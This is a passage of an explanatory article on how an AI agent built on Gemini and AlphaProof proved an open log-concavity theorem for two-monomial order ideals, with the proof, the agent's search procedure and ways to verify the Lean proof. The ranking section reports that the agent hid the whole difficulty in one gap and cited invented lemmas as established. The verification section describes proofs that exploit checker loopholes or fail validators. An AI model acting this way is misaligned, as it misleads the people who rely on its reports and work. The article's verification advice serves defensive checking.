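If both second differences are 1, then Δ²H(d+1) = 2 and the inequality to prove is 2H(d−1) ≤ ΔH(d)². The proof first shows that both boxes are in their upper range.

Since g has a nonzero second difference in degree d + 1, it has already started, so d + 1 ≥ c. If f were in its lower range, then d + 1 would be at most m₁(x), which is less than c. So f is in its upper range, and d + 1 ≥ m₁(x) + m₁(y) + 2. If g were in its lower range, then d + 1 − c would be at most m₂(y), which is at most m₁(y). That would give d + 1 ≤ m₁(x) + m₁(y) + 1, which contradicts the lower bound on d + 1 from f.

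The formulas for the upper range therefore apply to both boxes:

H(d−1) = r(r + 1) and ΔH(d) = −2r.

The margin is

ΔH(d)² − 2H(d−1) = 4r² − 2r(r + 1) = 2r(r − 1),

which is positive because r ≥ 3. This is the exact margin and not an estimate. For (2,3,4) and (5,2,2) with d = 8, we have r = 3, both boxes fall from 6 to 3, and the margin is 36 − 24 = 12.

### Steps that could be shorter

Several parts of the written proof are longer than they need to be. For example, case A2 lists an upper bound for g(d−1) that the argument doesn't use. Larger simplifications reduce the five cases to three short arguments.

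In cases A1 and B1, the order ideal still contains every monomial of degree d + 1. In A1, all of them divide m₁. In B1, a monomial of degree D whose exponent of x is less than c divides m₁, because D is at most m₁(y) and m₁(z). If the exponent of x is at least c, dividing by x^c leaves a monomial of degree D − c, which divides M_red. So in both cases H(d−1), H(d) and H(d+1) are consecutive triangular numbers, which are log-concave. In the example for B1, they are 3, 6 and 10.

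If all monomials of degree D are present, so are x^D, y^D and z^D. At least two of these powers must divide the same maximal monomial, since there are only two maximal monomials, so e is at least 2D. The degrees in A1 and B1 therefore lie in the first half of the sequence, where Zanello had already observed that log-concavity follows from earlier work. Iarrobino's short proof for Gorenstein sequences also starts with the triangular numbers.

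Cases A2 and B2 can share one argument, which also makes the shift step unnecessary. In both, one box is in its upper range in degree d + 1, so it falls by exactly r in degree d. The other box does not rise in degree d. For A2 this was shown above, and for B2 the inequality 2D ≥ e + c + 4 leaves enough room to go down one degree. So H falls by some number v that is at least r. By the upper bound, each box has at most r(r − 1)/2 divisors of degree d, and hence

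H(d−1) = H(d) + v ≤ r(r − 1) + v ≤ v(v − 1) + v = v².

This is the required inequality, since v² = ΔH(d)². In both numerical examples, r = 3, v = 4 and H(6) = 5, so the chain of inequalities is 9 = 5 + 4 ≤ 6 + 4 ≤ 12 + 4 = 16.

In case C, H(d−1), H(d) and H(d+1) are twice three consecutive triangular numbers. In the example, 12, 6, 2 is twice 6, 3, 1. Doubling every term multiplies both sides of the log-concavity inequality by four, so the inequality holds for the doubled terms exactly when it holds for the triangular numbers.

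After these simplifications, the interaction of two different box counts matters only in cases A2 and B2. Both occur where H is falling, the part of the sequence that the older methods had left open.

### Why the argument needs equal degrees

The argument for A2 and B2 uses the same r for the fall of one box and for the size of the other. This works only because both boxes end in the same degree.

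This is the problem with the earlier pair x³y³z³ and x⁹yz, which have degrees 9 and 11. In degree 8 the first box falls by 3. If the second box also ended in degree 9, it could have at most 3 divisors of degree 8. But it ends in degree 11, so the bound is 10, and it actually has 4, which is already too many.

### What breaks with four variables

In four variables, the divisors that the second monomial adds need not form a single shifted box, and the second difference of one box can exceed 1.

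Neither of these is the deepest obstacle, as a pair taken from Zanello's constructions shows. Let m₁ = x¹⁴y¹⁴z¹⁴ and m₂ = x⁴y⁴z⁴w³⁰, both of degree 42. Here m₂ has the larger exponent only in w, so the splitting works just as in three variables. With w in the role of x, we get c = 1, and M_red has the exponents 4, 4, 4 and 29. In degrees 28 to 30 the counts are:

| Degree | 28 | 29 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
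| f | 120 | 105 | 91 |
| g | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| H | 245 | 230 | 216 |

At d = 29, f has second difference 1 in the next degree and g has 0, which is the pattern of case A2. The second box is also not rising. But r = 15, so the argument requires g(29) to be at most 15 · 14/2 = 105, and g(29) is 125. The square of the drop is 15² = 225, which is less than H(28) = 245.

The bound fails because it counts monomials in three variables. There are 105 monomials of degree 13 in three variables but 560 in four, so a box with four sides can contain many more divisors at the same distance from its top. Replacing 105 with 560 would give a correct bound, but it would be too weak to prove anything here. No better estimate could make the argument work for this pair, because the sequence is not log-concave.

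### What breaks with three monomials

With three monomials in three variables, the splitting can fail. One example is yz², x²z and xy², all of degree 3. The divisors of xy² that divide neither of the other two are xy, y² and xy². They do not form a shifted box, because neither xy nor y² divides the other. The same thing happens whichever monomial comes last, because replacing x by y, y by z and z by x permutes the three monomials cyclically.

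For other triples a suitable order exists, and H is then a sum of three box counts, but the estimate that settles A2 and B2 is too weak. Suppose one box count falls by r while the other two stay the same. The difference between r² and the previous term of the falling count is still r(r − 1)/2, but now the other two counts must add up to no more than this difference. The upper bound allows each of them to be that large.

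This does not mean that log-concavity fails for three monomials. A box that stays level over three degrees in three variables is always well below the upper bound, and the long boxes in Zanello's construction narrowly fail to give a counterexample. A proof for type 3 would have to use finer information of this kind about how large a box count can be while it is barely falling, and would also have to handle triples that do not split into boxes. Boyle's proof of unimodality for three monomials does not provide that information, because unimodality does not limit how the size of the drops may change.

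### Other proofs

No other proof of the theorem, or simplification of this one, is known to have been published. For the ascent, an alternative is to combine the theorem of Boij and colleagues on the weak Lefschetz property with Iarrobino's argument.

As Zanello had foreseen, the argument also gives a new proof of unimodality, which uses counting where the earlier proof used linear algebra. It does not recover the weak Lefschetz property, which concerns multiplication maps and not only the dimensions of the layers.

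Iarrobino also mentions a link between log-concavity and the Hodge–Riemann property, a condition on the signs of certain quadratic forms associated with an algebra. This property explains why some other families of sequences are log-concave. No known proof derives the theorem about two monomials from it.

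## How the agent found the proof

The search started from a Lean file that stated the theorem and left its proof blank. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave this file to their full-featured agent, the most elaborate of the four they built with AlphaProof Nexus. They explain in detail how the agent works but report almost nothing about its run on this theorem, so we know the procedure and the final proof but not how the agent arrived at its ideas.

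### The input file

In Lean, the word "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof, and the compiler accepts the statement as if someone had proved it. Tsoukalas and colleagues call a file with such gaps a proof sketch. The first sketch has one gap, the entire proof, and the search succeeds when some sketch has no gaps left.

Markers in the file show where the agent can add definitions, auxiliary lemmas and proof steps, while the theorem itself stays fixed. A second kind of marker encloses a value that the agent may choose. For one Erdős problem, this value was the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the agent had to choose "true" or "false" and prove that its choice was correct. Zanello's question was also yes-or-no, but the paper does not specify whether the agent had to choose the answer or whether the file already stated that these sequences are log-concave.

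The user can also add notes in ordinary language and background results in Lean. The proof's first step, a formula for the split into two box counts, was already in the memoir that Boij and colleagues published in 2012. If the notes included that formula, the agent had the framework of the argument from the start. Tsoukalas and colleagues do not say whether there were notes for this problem. The formula may also have been in the language model's training data, so its appearance in the proof is weak evidence that the agent discovered it independently.

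### One episode

The full-featured agent runs several provers at once, and it ran ten in the experiments that compared it with simpler agents. Each prover uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google large language model, and works in episodes, each a single long conversation in which the model tries to improve one sketch.

A control program picks that sketch from a shared database, along with two others as inspiration. It then builds a prompt from the theorem, the chosen sketch, a plan in ordinary language, and the results of earlier attempts to fill gaps. It sometimes adds an instruction such as "combine ideas from prior attempts" or "try a completely new approach" to keep the provers from all trying the same thing.

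The model edits the file by replacing short passages, which is quicker than rewriting a long file. After every edit, the compiler checks the file and returns any error messages, which the model uses for its next edit. An episode allows at most 90 edits.

The model can also send gaps to AlphaProof, at most five times per episode. AlphaProof is an older Google DeepMind system that writes Lean proofs. As *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, it learned by trial and reward on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. For each gap, it returns one of three results:

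- **A proof**, which goes straight into the sketch.
- **A disproof**, which means that the missing statement is false and the plan has to change.
- **A failure**, which leaves the gap open and gives the model some feedback for its next attempt.

For very hard problems, AlphaProof can also generate millions of variants and train on them before trying the original. Tsoukalas and colleagues did not use this mode, because they preferred to devote the computing power to the language models. They typically limited AlphaProof to 400 search simulations per gap.

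An episode on Erdős problem 125 illustrates the process. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one written in base 3 and the other in base 4, both using only the digits 0 and 1. In the first call, AlphaProof filled three of four gaps in the proof in about ten minutes. The fourth was the main claim, that these sums have lower density zero, meaning that they become arbitrarily sparse at some large scales. The model concluded that this step was too big and split it into smaller lemmas. After further edits, a second call filled the remaining gaps in less than three minutes.

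No such record of the log-concavity theorem has appeared. A natural gap in that proof would be the statement that the second difference of a box count is at most 1. The short inequalities in the written proof also seem well suited to this division into small steps, but it is not known which of them, if any, AlphaProof proved.

At the end of an episode, the system checks that the theorem is unchanged and tries one last time to fill the remaining gaps with AlphaProof. It records every gap already proved or disproved for any prover, so it can reuse those results. If gaps remain, the sketch goes into the database, where other provers can continue from it.

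### How the agent ranks unfinished sketches

An evolutionary search keeps the better attempts and builds on them, so it needs a way to compare incomplete proofs. The compiler can check whether a proof is complete, but not how promising an incomplete one is. The agent takes several components from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for computer programs. AlphaEvolve can score each program with a number, such as its running time, but there is no such number for an incomplete proof.

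The agent therefore uses a second, cheaper language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rank sketches seven at a time. The model is instructed to prioritize the overall strategy, then how the sketch divides the problem, and then logical correctness. A sketch may leave a gap for a routine technical step, but not for the main idea of the proof.

This distinction addresses a common failure. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best sketches for a sample of problems that the agent had not solved, they found that it often left the whole difficulty in one gap that restated the theorem in slightly different words. The model did this even when told not to. For the log-concavity theorem, such a sketch might prove the inequality where the sequence rises and leave a single gap for the part where it falls. It would look half finished, but the rising part was already known and the gap would be the open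 problem. Other sketches relied on invented lemmas that the model described as established results.

The system turns the rankings into Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. It estimates a strength λ for each sketch and assumes that sketch s ranks above sketch t with probability λₛ / (λₛ + λₜ). The rating is

Elo = 1200 + 400 · log₁₀ λ.

A sketch with ten times the strength of another has 400 more points and, under the model, a 10 in 11 chance of ranking higher when the two are compared.

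If the provers always continued from the sketch with the highest rating, they could spend the entire search on one bad idea. The control program therefore takes the 64 sketches with the highest ratings and adds a bonus for those it has rarely used:

score = q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1).

Here q is the rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is the number of times the program has picked this sketch, and V is the total number of picks among the 64.

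Suppose V is 100. The top sketch has q = 1, and if the program has already picked it nine times, its score is 1 + 2/10 = 1.2. A new sketch with q = 0.5 scores 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the program picks it next. If two episodes on the new sketch make no progress and the ratings stay the same, its score falls to about 1.17, and the top sketch again has the higher score.

### The trial in algebraic geometry

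The log-concavity theorem came from a trial in which Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the full-featured agent eight problems in algebraic geometry, ranging from textbook-style exercises to open research questions on Hilbert functions. Four were open, and the agent solved two of them. They describe only the log-concavity problem, and they do not name the other three open problems or report how the agent did on the four that were not open. The Lean proof of the theorem is in the algebraic geometry folder of their public repository. They state that the repository includes all their Lean proofs, so the second solution should be there too, but it would not identify the two open problems that the agent failed to solve.

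The agent solved two of the four open problems in the algebraic geometry trial, a much higher success rate than it achieved elsewhere. It solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, and 44 of 492 conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences, or about 9%. But the problems were chosen very differently. The Erdős set included every problem that volunteers had already stated in Lean in a particular public repository. Gemini selected 500 conjectures from the encyclopedia that looked suitable for automated proof, and 492 remained after a software update. Team members picked the algebraic geometry problems and have not published their criteria. With only four problems, the success rate is weak evidence of how the agent would do on others in the field.

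The log-concavity question was well suited to this method. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agents have done best in fields like number theory, combinatorics and convex optimization. Lean's mathematics library covers these fields well, and their problems often split into manageable parts. Algebraic geometry is not one of their examples, but this question is essentially a counting problem, so the agent did not need any theory of algebras.

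### What people did and what the agent did

People chose the problem, the agent searched for a proof, and people then checked the solution and wrote a readable version. The Decoder wrote that "Humans only step in at the very end to check the results", but before the search someone has to find a question that is open, interesting and within reach, and state it correctly in Lean.

Tsoukalas and colleagues list who contributed to each kind of task, but not who worked on which problem. Five of the twenty authors identified problems and validated solutions, and seven worked on stating problems in Lean. Six wrote the readable proofs, and a seventh supplied agent-generated drafts. The readable proof of the log-concavity theorem is therefore a translation of the Lean proof, possibly made with help from such a draft. This makes it hard to tell whether features such as the unused bound in case A2 come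 from the Lean proof or from the translation.

Gergely Bérczi of Aarhus University is the only author from outside Google. According to the university, Bérczi was the first research mathematician to work with the system, identified suitable problems, validated solutions and helped write the readable proofs. Bérczi is not among the seven who stated problems in Lean.

Bérczi probably proposed the log-concavity question or at least helped select it, although neither source confirms this. He is an algebraic geometer who has studied monomial ideals as points of a Hilbert scheme, a space whose points represent ideals. For instance, the ideal that gives the sequence 1, 3, 6, 8, 6, 2 is a point of the Hilbert scheme for quotients of dimension 26.

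Bérczi was also working on log-concavity in a separate project with other AI tools. In *Positivity in classical enumerative geometry*, Bérczi and Fehér (2026) describe using AlphaEvolve to look for formulas, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Google DeepMind's Co-Mathematician to prove statements about them. Between these steps, they reformulated the problem themselves and decided what to try next. By contrast, once AlphaProof Nexus has its input file, it works without human help until it finds a proof or runs out of budget.

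### Cost, running time and simpler agents

Tsoukalas and colleagues give detailed figures for the nine Erdős problems that the agent solved, but not for the log-concavity theorem.

| | Nine Erdős problems | Log-concavity theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof and readable proof | published | published |
| Example of an episode | one, for problem 125 | none |
| Limit on the search | 3,000 episodes per problem | not reported |
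| Cost | a few hundred dollars per problem | not reported |
| Running time | measured, with a limit of 48 hours | not reported |
| Repeat runs | 10 or 100 attempts per problem, depending on the agent | none known |
| Simpler agents | three tested | no test known |

Some coverage does not make this difference clear. The Decoder mentions the question about Hilbert functions and then gives the cost as a few hundred dollars "per problem", as if the figure applied to every result. Aarhus University's statement that the system works for "hours or days" describes the system in general.

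The Erdős figures do not provide a good estimate of this theorem's cost either, because they vary so much. On one of the nine solved problems, the average cost was below about $25 for every agent tested, while on others it ran to several hundred dollars. The figures also leave out the failures. The agent solved nine of the 353 problems it tried, or about one in 39. A full account of the algebraic geometry trial's cost would have to include the open problems that the agent failed to solve.

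To find out which parts of the full-featured agent were necessary, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested three simpler agents on the same nine problems. The basic agent uses only Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Lean compiler. Its provers work separately, and each continues from its own last sketch. The second agent adds AlphaProof to the basic agent, and the third instead adds the shared database and the ratings.

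The basic agent also solved all nine problems when given 100 independent attempts at each. The full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, numbers 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others. The shared database helped only when several provers used it at once. With a single prover, the full-featured agent did worse than the basic one.

The language model made the biggest difference. When the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of two smaller models, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems in 100 attempts each. AlphaProof alone also solved none, even with about 64 hours of computing time per problem on one of Google's specialized chips.

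This comparison is biased because it includes only problems that the full-featured agent had already solved. It therefore cannot show whether the basic agent would have solved some of the other 344, or how it would do on the log-concavity theorem. That theorem's proof is elementary and splits into short cases, so the basic agent might well have found it too, but no one is known to have tried.

Other people could run such a test with only the formal statement, a language model and Lean. Others have already done this with the conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences. The post *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* presents proofs that language models found using the team's formal statements.

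## How to check the formal proof

When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the definitions in the file and a few basic axioms. Lean cannot check whether this formal statement matches the question Zanello asked, so a person has to compare the two.

Lean's guarantee is strong because it depends on very little code. Lean translates every proof into a fully detailed form and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each inference in the same way regardless of who or what wrote the proof. Several programmers have also written independent kernels. According to slides from Lean (2026), a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

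*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the same suspicion as proofs from someone who may be trying to cheat. This makes sense even if the AI has no bad intent, because a search that stops as soon as a checker accepts its output will also stop if that output exploits a loophole in the checker.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

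The same agent produced valid proofs of statements that differed from the intended questions. In two of these cases, Erdős problems 125 and 741, the difference came from the word "density".

The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of the numbers up to N that belong to the set. This limit need not exist. For example, one in nine of the numbers up to 9,999 begins with the digit 1, but about five in nine of the numbers up to 19,999 do. The fraction keeps rising and falling between these values as N grows, so the set of numbers that begin with 1 has a lower density of 1/9, an upper density of 5/9 and no natural density.

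The first part of problem 741 starts with a set A whose sums of two members form a set of positive density. Can we always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density? Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the agent first proved the answer is no for natural density. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online catalogue of Erdős problems, pointed out that Erdős had probably meant upper density. The agent then proved the answer is yes for upper density.

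The correction to problem 125 replaced natural density with lower density. The answer is no for both versions, but the corrected result is stronger, because a set can lack a natural density just because the fraction of integers up to N that belong to it keeps oscillating as N grows.

The third case is problem 57 on mathematician Ben Green's list, which asks whether two spaces of functions on a group are the same. The agent solved a version with real-valued functions, but Green told the team that the question was about complex-valued ones, and the agent could not immediately solve that version. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample on the group with three elements. The team wrote a Lean statement that this counterexample disproves the conjecture, and the agent proved the statement.

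Errors in formal statements are common. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau et al., 2026) describes the public collection of 7,559 Lean statements from which the agent's Erdős problems came. Contributors have corrected 291 wrong statements in the collection. More than 80% of the errors were mistakes in translating a correct text into Lean, while others arose because the original text was wrong or left out a detail. Zanello's question uses only terms with standard definitions, so a translation mistake is the main risk here too.

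### Find the file and read the statement

The Lean proof is in the public GitHub repository alphaproof-nexus-results, in the folder APNOutputs/AICollaborator/AlgebraicGeometry. The supplement links to this folder and not to a particular file, so we first have to confirm which theorem a file contains. Its links need checking anyway, since the one for the second part of Erdős problem 741 leads to the file for problem 12.

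Lean checks the proof, so we only need to read the theorem, every definition it uses, and any assumptions declared above it. Rute (2025) warned on a Lean forum that contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem can make a worthless proof look believable. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean's kernel would accept the proof.

A minimal Lean version of the theorem could look like this. It is an illustration and does not come from the repository.

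```lean
import Mathlib

def H (m₁ m₂ : Fin 3 → ℕ) (d : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.Iic m₁ ∪ Finset.Iic m₂).filter
    (fun u => ∑ i, u i = d)).card

theorem log_concave (m₁ m₂ : Fin 3 → ℕ) (d : ℕ)
    (hne : m₁ ≠ m₂)
    (hdeg : ∑ i, m₁ i = ∑ i, m₂ i)
    (hpos : 0 < d) (hlt : d < ∑ i, m₁ i) :
    H m₁ m₂ (d - 1) * H m₁ m₂ (d + 1) ≤ H m₁ m₂ d ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

Here `Fin 3 → ℕ` is the type of exponent triples, and `Finset.Iic m₁` is the box of m₁. H is defined as the number of triples in the union of the two boxes whose exponents add up to d. The theorem assumes that the two monomials are different and have the same degree, and that d lies strictly between 0 and that degree. The last line before `sorry` is the log-concavity inequality.

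The written version in the supplement starts from an order ideal with two maximal monomials, so a Lean file that follows it has more definitions to compare. For each one, we should check whether it makes the theorem stronger or weaker than intended.

An accepted proof makes it very unlikely that the statement is too strong, because a statement that is too strong is usually false and then has no proof. For example, without the assumption of equal degrees, x³y³z³ and x⁹yz would be a counterexample. A strict inequality would fail for x⁷yz and x⁸y, whose sequence is 1, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 2.

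The more dangerous errors make the theorem easier to prove. Lean would accept a correct proof despite any of the errors in the last column of this table:

| Term | Correct definition | Error that weakens the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Order ideal | Contains every divisor of each member | Contains every multiple of each member. No finite non-empty set does. |
| Maximal monomial | Divides no other member | Is a multiple of every member. A set has at most one such monomial, so type 2 would be impossible. |
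| Pure | All maximal monomials have the same degree | All members have the same degree. The only non-empty order ideal like this is {1}. |
| Codimension 3 | Each variable occurs in at least one of the two monomials | Each variable occurs in both. This excludes pairs such as y³z⁴ and x³y²z². |
| Log-concave | h(i)² ≥ h(i−1) · h(i+1) for all inner terms | The ratios h(i)/h(i−1) never increase, with division of natural numbers. Lean rounds this division down, so 10, 5, 4 would pass. |

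With any of the first three errors, no order ideal would satisfy all the assumptions, so the theorem would be vacuously true. A good way to guard against this is to prove in Lean that a known example satisfies the assumptions and has the right counts. For instance, the order ideal generated by xy²z² and x³yz should have counts 1, 3, 6, 8, 6, 2.

Tsoukalas and colleagues used a similar safeguard for the conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Before the agent could attempt a conjecture, it had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, which reused those statements, still warns that some may not match the intended conjecture. Tsoukalas and colleagues do not mention any such tests for the log-concavity theorem.

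An unnecessary assumption is sometimes harmless. According to Firsching and colleagues, the Lean statement of Erdős problem 124 once included an extra assumption by mistake, but the AI-generated proof did not use it. In the illustration above, the assumption that the monomials are different is also unnecessary, because log-concavity holds for a single box.

Readers who know Lean can also write their own version of the theorem and derive it from the published one. If the kernel accepts the derivation, the published theorem is at least as strong as theirs, and they only have to trust their own definitions.

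### Compile the file and list its axioms

Tsoukalas and colleagues used Lean 4.27. A Lean project normally records its version in a file called `lean-toolchain`. It is best to check the proof with exactly that version because Lean and its mathematics library change quickly. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) reports that 100 of 143 archived Lean projects stopped compiling under a preliminary release of version 4.33. An error under a newer version is therefore weak evidence against a proof.

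The command `lake build` compiles the project. If it finishes without errors or warnings, the kernel has accepted the proofs in it. To see what the theorem depends on, we add this line after it, with the theorem's actual name:

```lean
#print axioms log_concave
```

The result should contain no axioms other than these three, which are standard in Lean:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
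- `Classical.choice`: we can choose an element from any non-empty type.
- `Quot.sound`: related objects become equal when we form a quotient.

If `sorryAx` appears, the proof has a gap. This test is more reliable than searching the file for the word "sorry", which may occur in a harmless comment or be hidden in an imported file. Any other axiom is an assumption that we would have to justify separately. `Lean.trustCompiler`, for instance, means that the proof relies on the results of compiled code, which the kernel does not check.

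### SafeVerify and Comparator

A malicious file could interfere with Lean itself, for example by adding a theorem without having the kernel check it. Validators guard against this by rechecking the compiled proof separately.

AlphaProof Nexus checks every finished proof with a validator called SafeVerify. It takes two compiled files: a target that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a submission that contains the proof. According to the documentation in Reservoir's *SafeVerify* entry, the program runs the contents of both files through the kernel again, then checks that every theorem in the target appears in the submission with the same name and statement, that the definitions are unchanged, and that the submission uses only the three standard axioms.

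If a definition in the target depends on `sorry`, the submission may change it, because SafeVerify treats it as something to be filled in. The target for the log-concavity theorem should therefore contain complete definitions of all the terms in the table above. SafeVerify does not recheck imported libraries by default. Its documentation recommends compiling untrusted files in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they cannot damage the system.

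We can run SafeVerify ourselves with a target made by deleting the proof from the published file, but this only checks that the proof proves the published statement. Writing the target ourselves also tests whether that statement is the one we want, but the names and definitions then have to match the published ones exactly.

Comparator, a newer tool, offers more protection. The user writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file, and Comparator compiles the proposed proof in a sandbox. It then checks, outside the sandbox, that the statement matches the challenge and runs the proof through the kernel again. According to its documentation on Reservoir, it can also use nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

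*EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that runs Comparator on every AI-generated proof before returning the proof to the user. No published Comparator check of the log-concavity proof is known.

AXLE's *verify proof* tool makes a similar comparison but lets users list theorems that may still contain `sorry`, so we should check that this list is empty before relying on a positive result.

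Validators catch some proofs that pass an ordinary check. On a Lean forum, Patel (2025) reported AI-generated solutions that compiled without `sorry` but failed SafeVerify. Another participant suggested that validators might also reject correct proofs over trivial differences in the files, so it is worth reading the error message before concluding that a rejected proof is wrong.

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that could let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. Comparator protected against the first, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), but not against the second, described in its *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Nanoda did not have the second bug, but an attacker could fool both kernels by combining that bug with a different one in nanoda.

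Lean 4.27 is older than both fixes, so rechecking the log-concavity proof with a corrected kernel would be sensible. The practical risk is small, because exploiting either bug takes specially constructed code. The written proof is also short enough for a mathematician to check without Lean.

### Test the theorem by listing pairs

A check that needs no Lean is to list all pairs of monomials of a given degree, compute their sequences and test each one. There are 11 · 10 / 2 = 55 monomials of degree 9 in three variables, and therefore 55 · 54 / 2 = 1,485 pairs. Each sequence has eight inner terms, which makes 11,880 inequalities. This Python program tests them all:

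```python
from itertools import combinations, product

def sequence(*monomials):
    divisors = set()
    for m in monomials:
        divisors |= set(product(*(range(k + 1) for k in m)))
    h = [0] * (max(map(sum, monomials)) + 1)
    for u in divisors:
        h[sum(u)] += 1
    return h

def failures(h):
    return [i for i in range(1, len(h) - 1)
            if h[i]**2 < h[i-1] * h[i+1]]

e = 9
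monomials = [(a, b, e - a - b)
             for a in range(e + 1) for b in range(e + 1 - a)]

for m1, m2 in combinations(monomials, 2):
    h = sequence(m1, m2)
    if failures(h):
        print(m1, m2, h)
```

The function `sequence` collects the divisors of the given monomials in a set, so it counts shared divisors only once. The function `failures` lists the degrees where log-concavity fails. If the theorem is true, the program prints nothing.

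A faulty program might also print nothing, so we should first test ours on known cases. For example, `sequence((2,3,4), (5,2,2))` should return 1, 3, 6, 10, 14, 17, 16, 12, 6, 2. The program should also detect failures, reporting degree 9 for Zanello's four monomials (4,4,4), (10,1,1), (1,10,1) and (1,1,10), and degree 8 for (3,3,3) and (9,1,1), whose degrees differ.

Renaming the variables does not change a sequence, so only 265 of the 1,485 pairs are essentially different, few enough to check with a spreadsheet. Changing `e` tests other degrees, and degrees 1 to 9 together have 3,861 pairs.

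If the program found a failure and the Lean proof still passed every check, the most likely explanation would be that the formal statement differs from the intended one.

A run without failures confirms the theorem only for the degrees tested. For example, a search through small degrees would have missed Zanello's four-variable family, which starts in degree 42, where there are about 100 million pairs of monomials.

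The program also doesn't check the Lean file, because it uses its own definitions, but it can supply the correct counts for test examples in Lean. With a few more lines of code, it can also test steps of the written proof, such as the split into two boxes and the claim that the second difference is at most 2. If one of those steps were wrong, a counterexample might well appear among the small pairs.

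## How much the result is worth

A correct proof can still add little to mathematics, for instance if someone had already proved the theorem. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats originality, significance and outside review as a separate kind of evidence, which no proof checker can supply. The log-concavity theorem appears to be new and moderately difficult. It has no known applications, and specialists have published little or nothing about it.

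### Was the theorem already known?

The best evidence that the theorem is new is that Zanello and Iarrobino, who asked the question and know the small literature on these sequences well, both described this case as open. A specialist journal then reviewed Zanello's paper, and a referee who knew of a proof could have pointed it out. No earlier or independent proof is known.

The theorem also doesn't follow from simply combining published results. The older general results allow the list 1, 3, 6, 9, 3, 2. It satisfies Hibi's inequalities and the conditions that come from the weak Lefschetz property, since its differences up to the peak, 1, 2, 3, 3, form an O-sequence and it falls strictly after the peak. The new theorem excludes this list because it is not log-concave, as 3² = 9 is less than 9 · 2 = 18.

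However, part of the proof was already in print, since the split into two boxes comes from the memoir by Boij and colleagues. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, discuss this kind of overlap, following a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one extreme, a model reproduces a solution from its training data, and towards the other, it recombines known results in a way that can amount to real research. The log-concavity proof seems to be closer to recombination, because the known formula does not explain the descent of the sequence.

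### Why novelty needs checking: Erdős problems 846 and 12

Two other results from the same project show how easily an "open" problem can have a close relative in the literature.

Problem 846 concerns infinite sets of points in the plane. Suppose that from any finite part of such a set we can pick at least a fixed share of the points, such as half, with no three on a line. The agent solved the problem by proving that the whole set need not be a union of finitely many sets, each with no three points on a line.

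Its construction starts with an infinite network in which every two nodes are joined by an edge. Each node gets a number from a fast-growing sequence, and the edge between the numbers a and b becomes the point

(a + b, a² + ab + b²).

The three edges of a triangle with nodes a, b and c then become three points on a line of slope a + b + c. For example, the nodes 1, 2 and 4 give the points (3, 7), (5, 21) and (6, 28), which lie on a line of slope 7. If the numbers grow fast enough, no other three edges give points on a line, so the question about lines becomes a question about triangles.

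Two classical facts then answer it. We can divide the nodes of a finite network into two groups so that at least half the edges run between the groups, and those edges contain no triangle. But if we sort the edges of the infinite network into finitely many classes, then by Ramsey's theorem one class contains a triangle. The set of points therefore meets the condition with a share of one half, but it is not a finite union of the required kind.

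An OpenAI model reportedly solved this problem too, and the answer reportedly follows from earlier work. Tsoukalas and colleagues cite a February 2026 paper by Putterman, Sawhney and Valiant, "On infinite sets with no 3 on a line". They also cite a 2024 paper by Reiher, Rödl and Sales on "colouring versus density", the same contrast between sorting a whole set into classes and picking a large share of its finite parts. The table of results in the main text lists 846 only as an open problem that the agent resolved.

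Problem 12 asks how dense an infinite set of positive whole numbers can be if no member divides the sum of two larger members. The agent built such a set from separate blocks, each containing only numbers between some P and 1.1P. If a is in a block, any two larger members of that block add up to more than 2a but at most 2.2a, so a cannot divide their sum. For example, 100 does not divide 103 + 108 = 211, because 211 lies between 200 and 300. To prevent conflicts between blocks, the proof uses the Chinese remainder theorem, which provides numbers with prescribed remainders.

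This solution reportedly needed only a small change to an old construction. That affects how we read the project's headline results, because the two questions "open for 56 years" are the two parts of problem 12. They also count as two of the nine solved Erdős problems, although the second part, as the team's table summarizes it, implies the first. The first asks for a set with at least a constant times √N members up to N. The second provides sets with about N^0.9 members, which grows faster than √N, or N to any other power below 1.

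Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich, writing with colleagues, describes a similar reaction among mathematicians to the results as a whole. His impression is that some solutions made progress on small questions that people had tried and failed to answer, while others were only partial or paralleled existing literature that nobody had recognized as a route to a proof.

The log-concavity theorem is probably less likely than Erdős's problems to have a forgotten earlier proof. Erdős's problems span so many fields that nobody can know all the relevant literature, whereas Zanello's question came from a specialist who had just surveyed the exact case. But the theorem makes sense without any algebra, so a combinatorialist could have studied the same counts as the sizes of the levels in a union of two boxes, without using the term "pure O-sequence". A thorough search would have to cover the combinatorial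 vocabulary too.

### How difficult was it?

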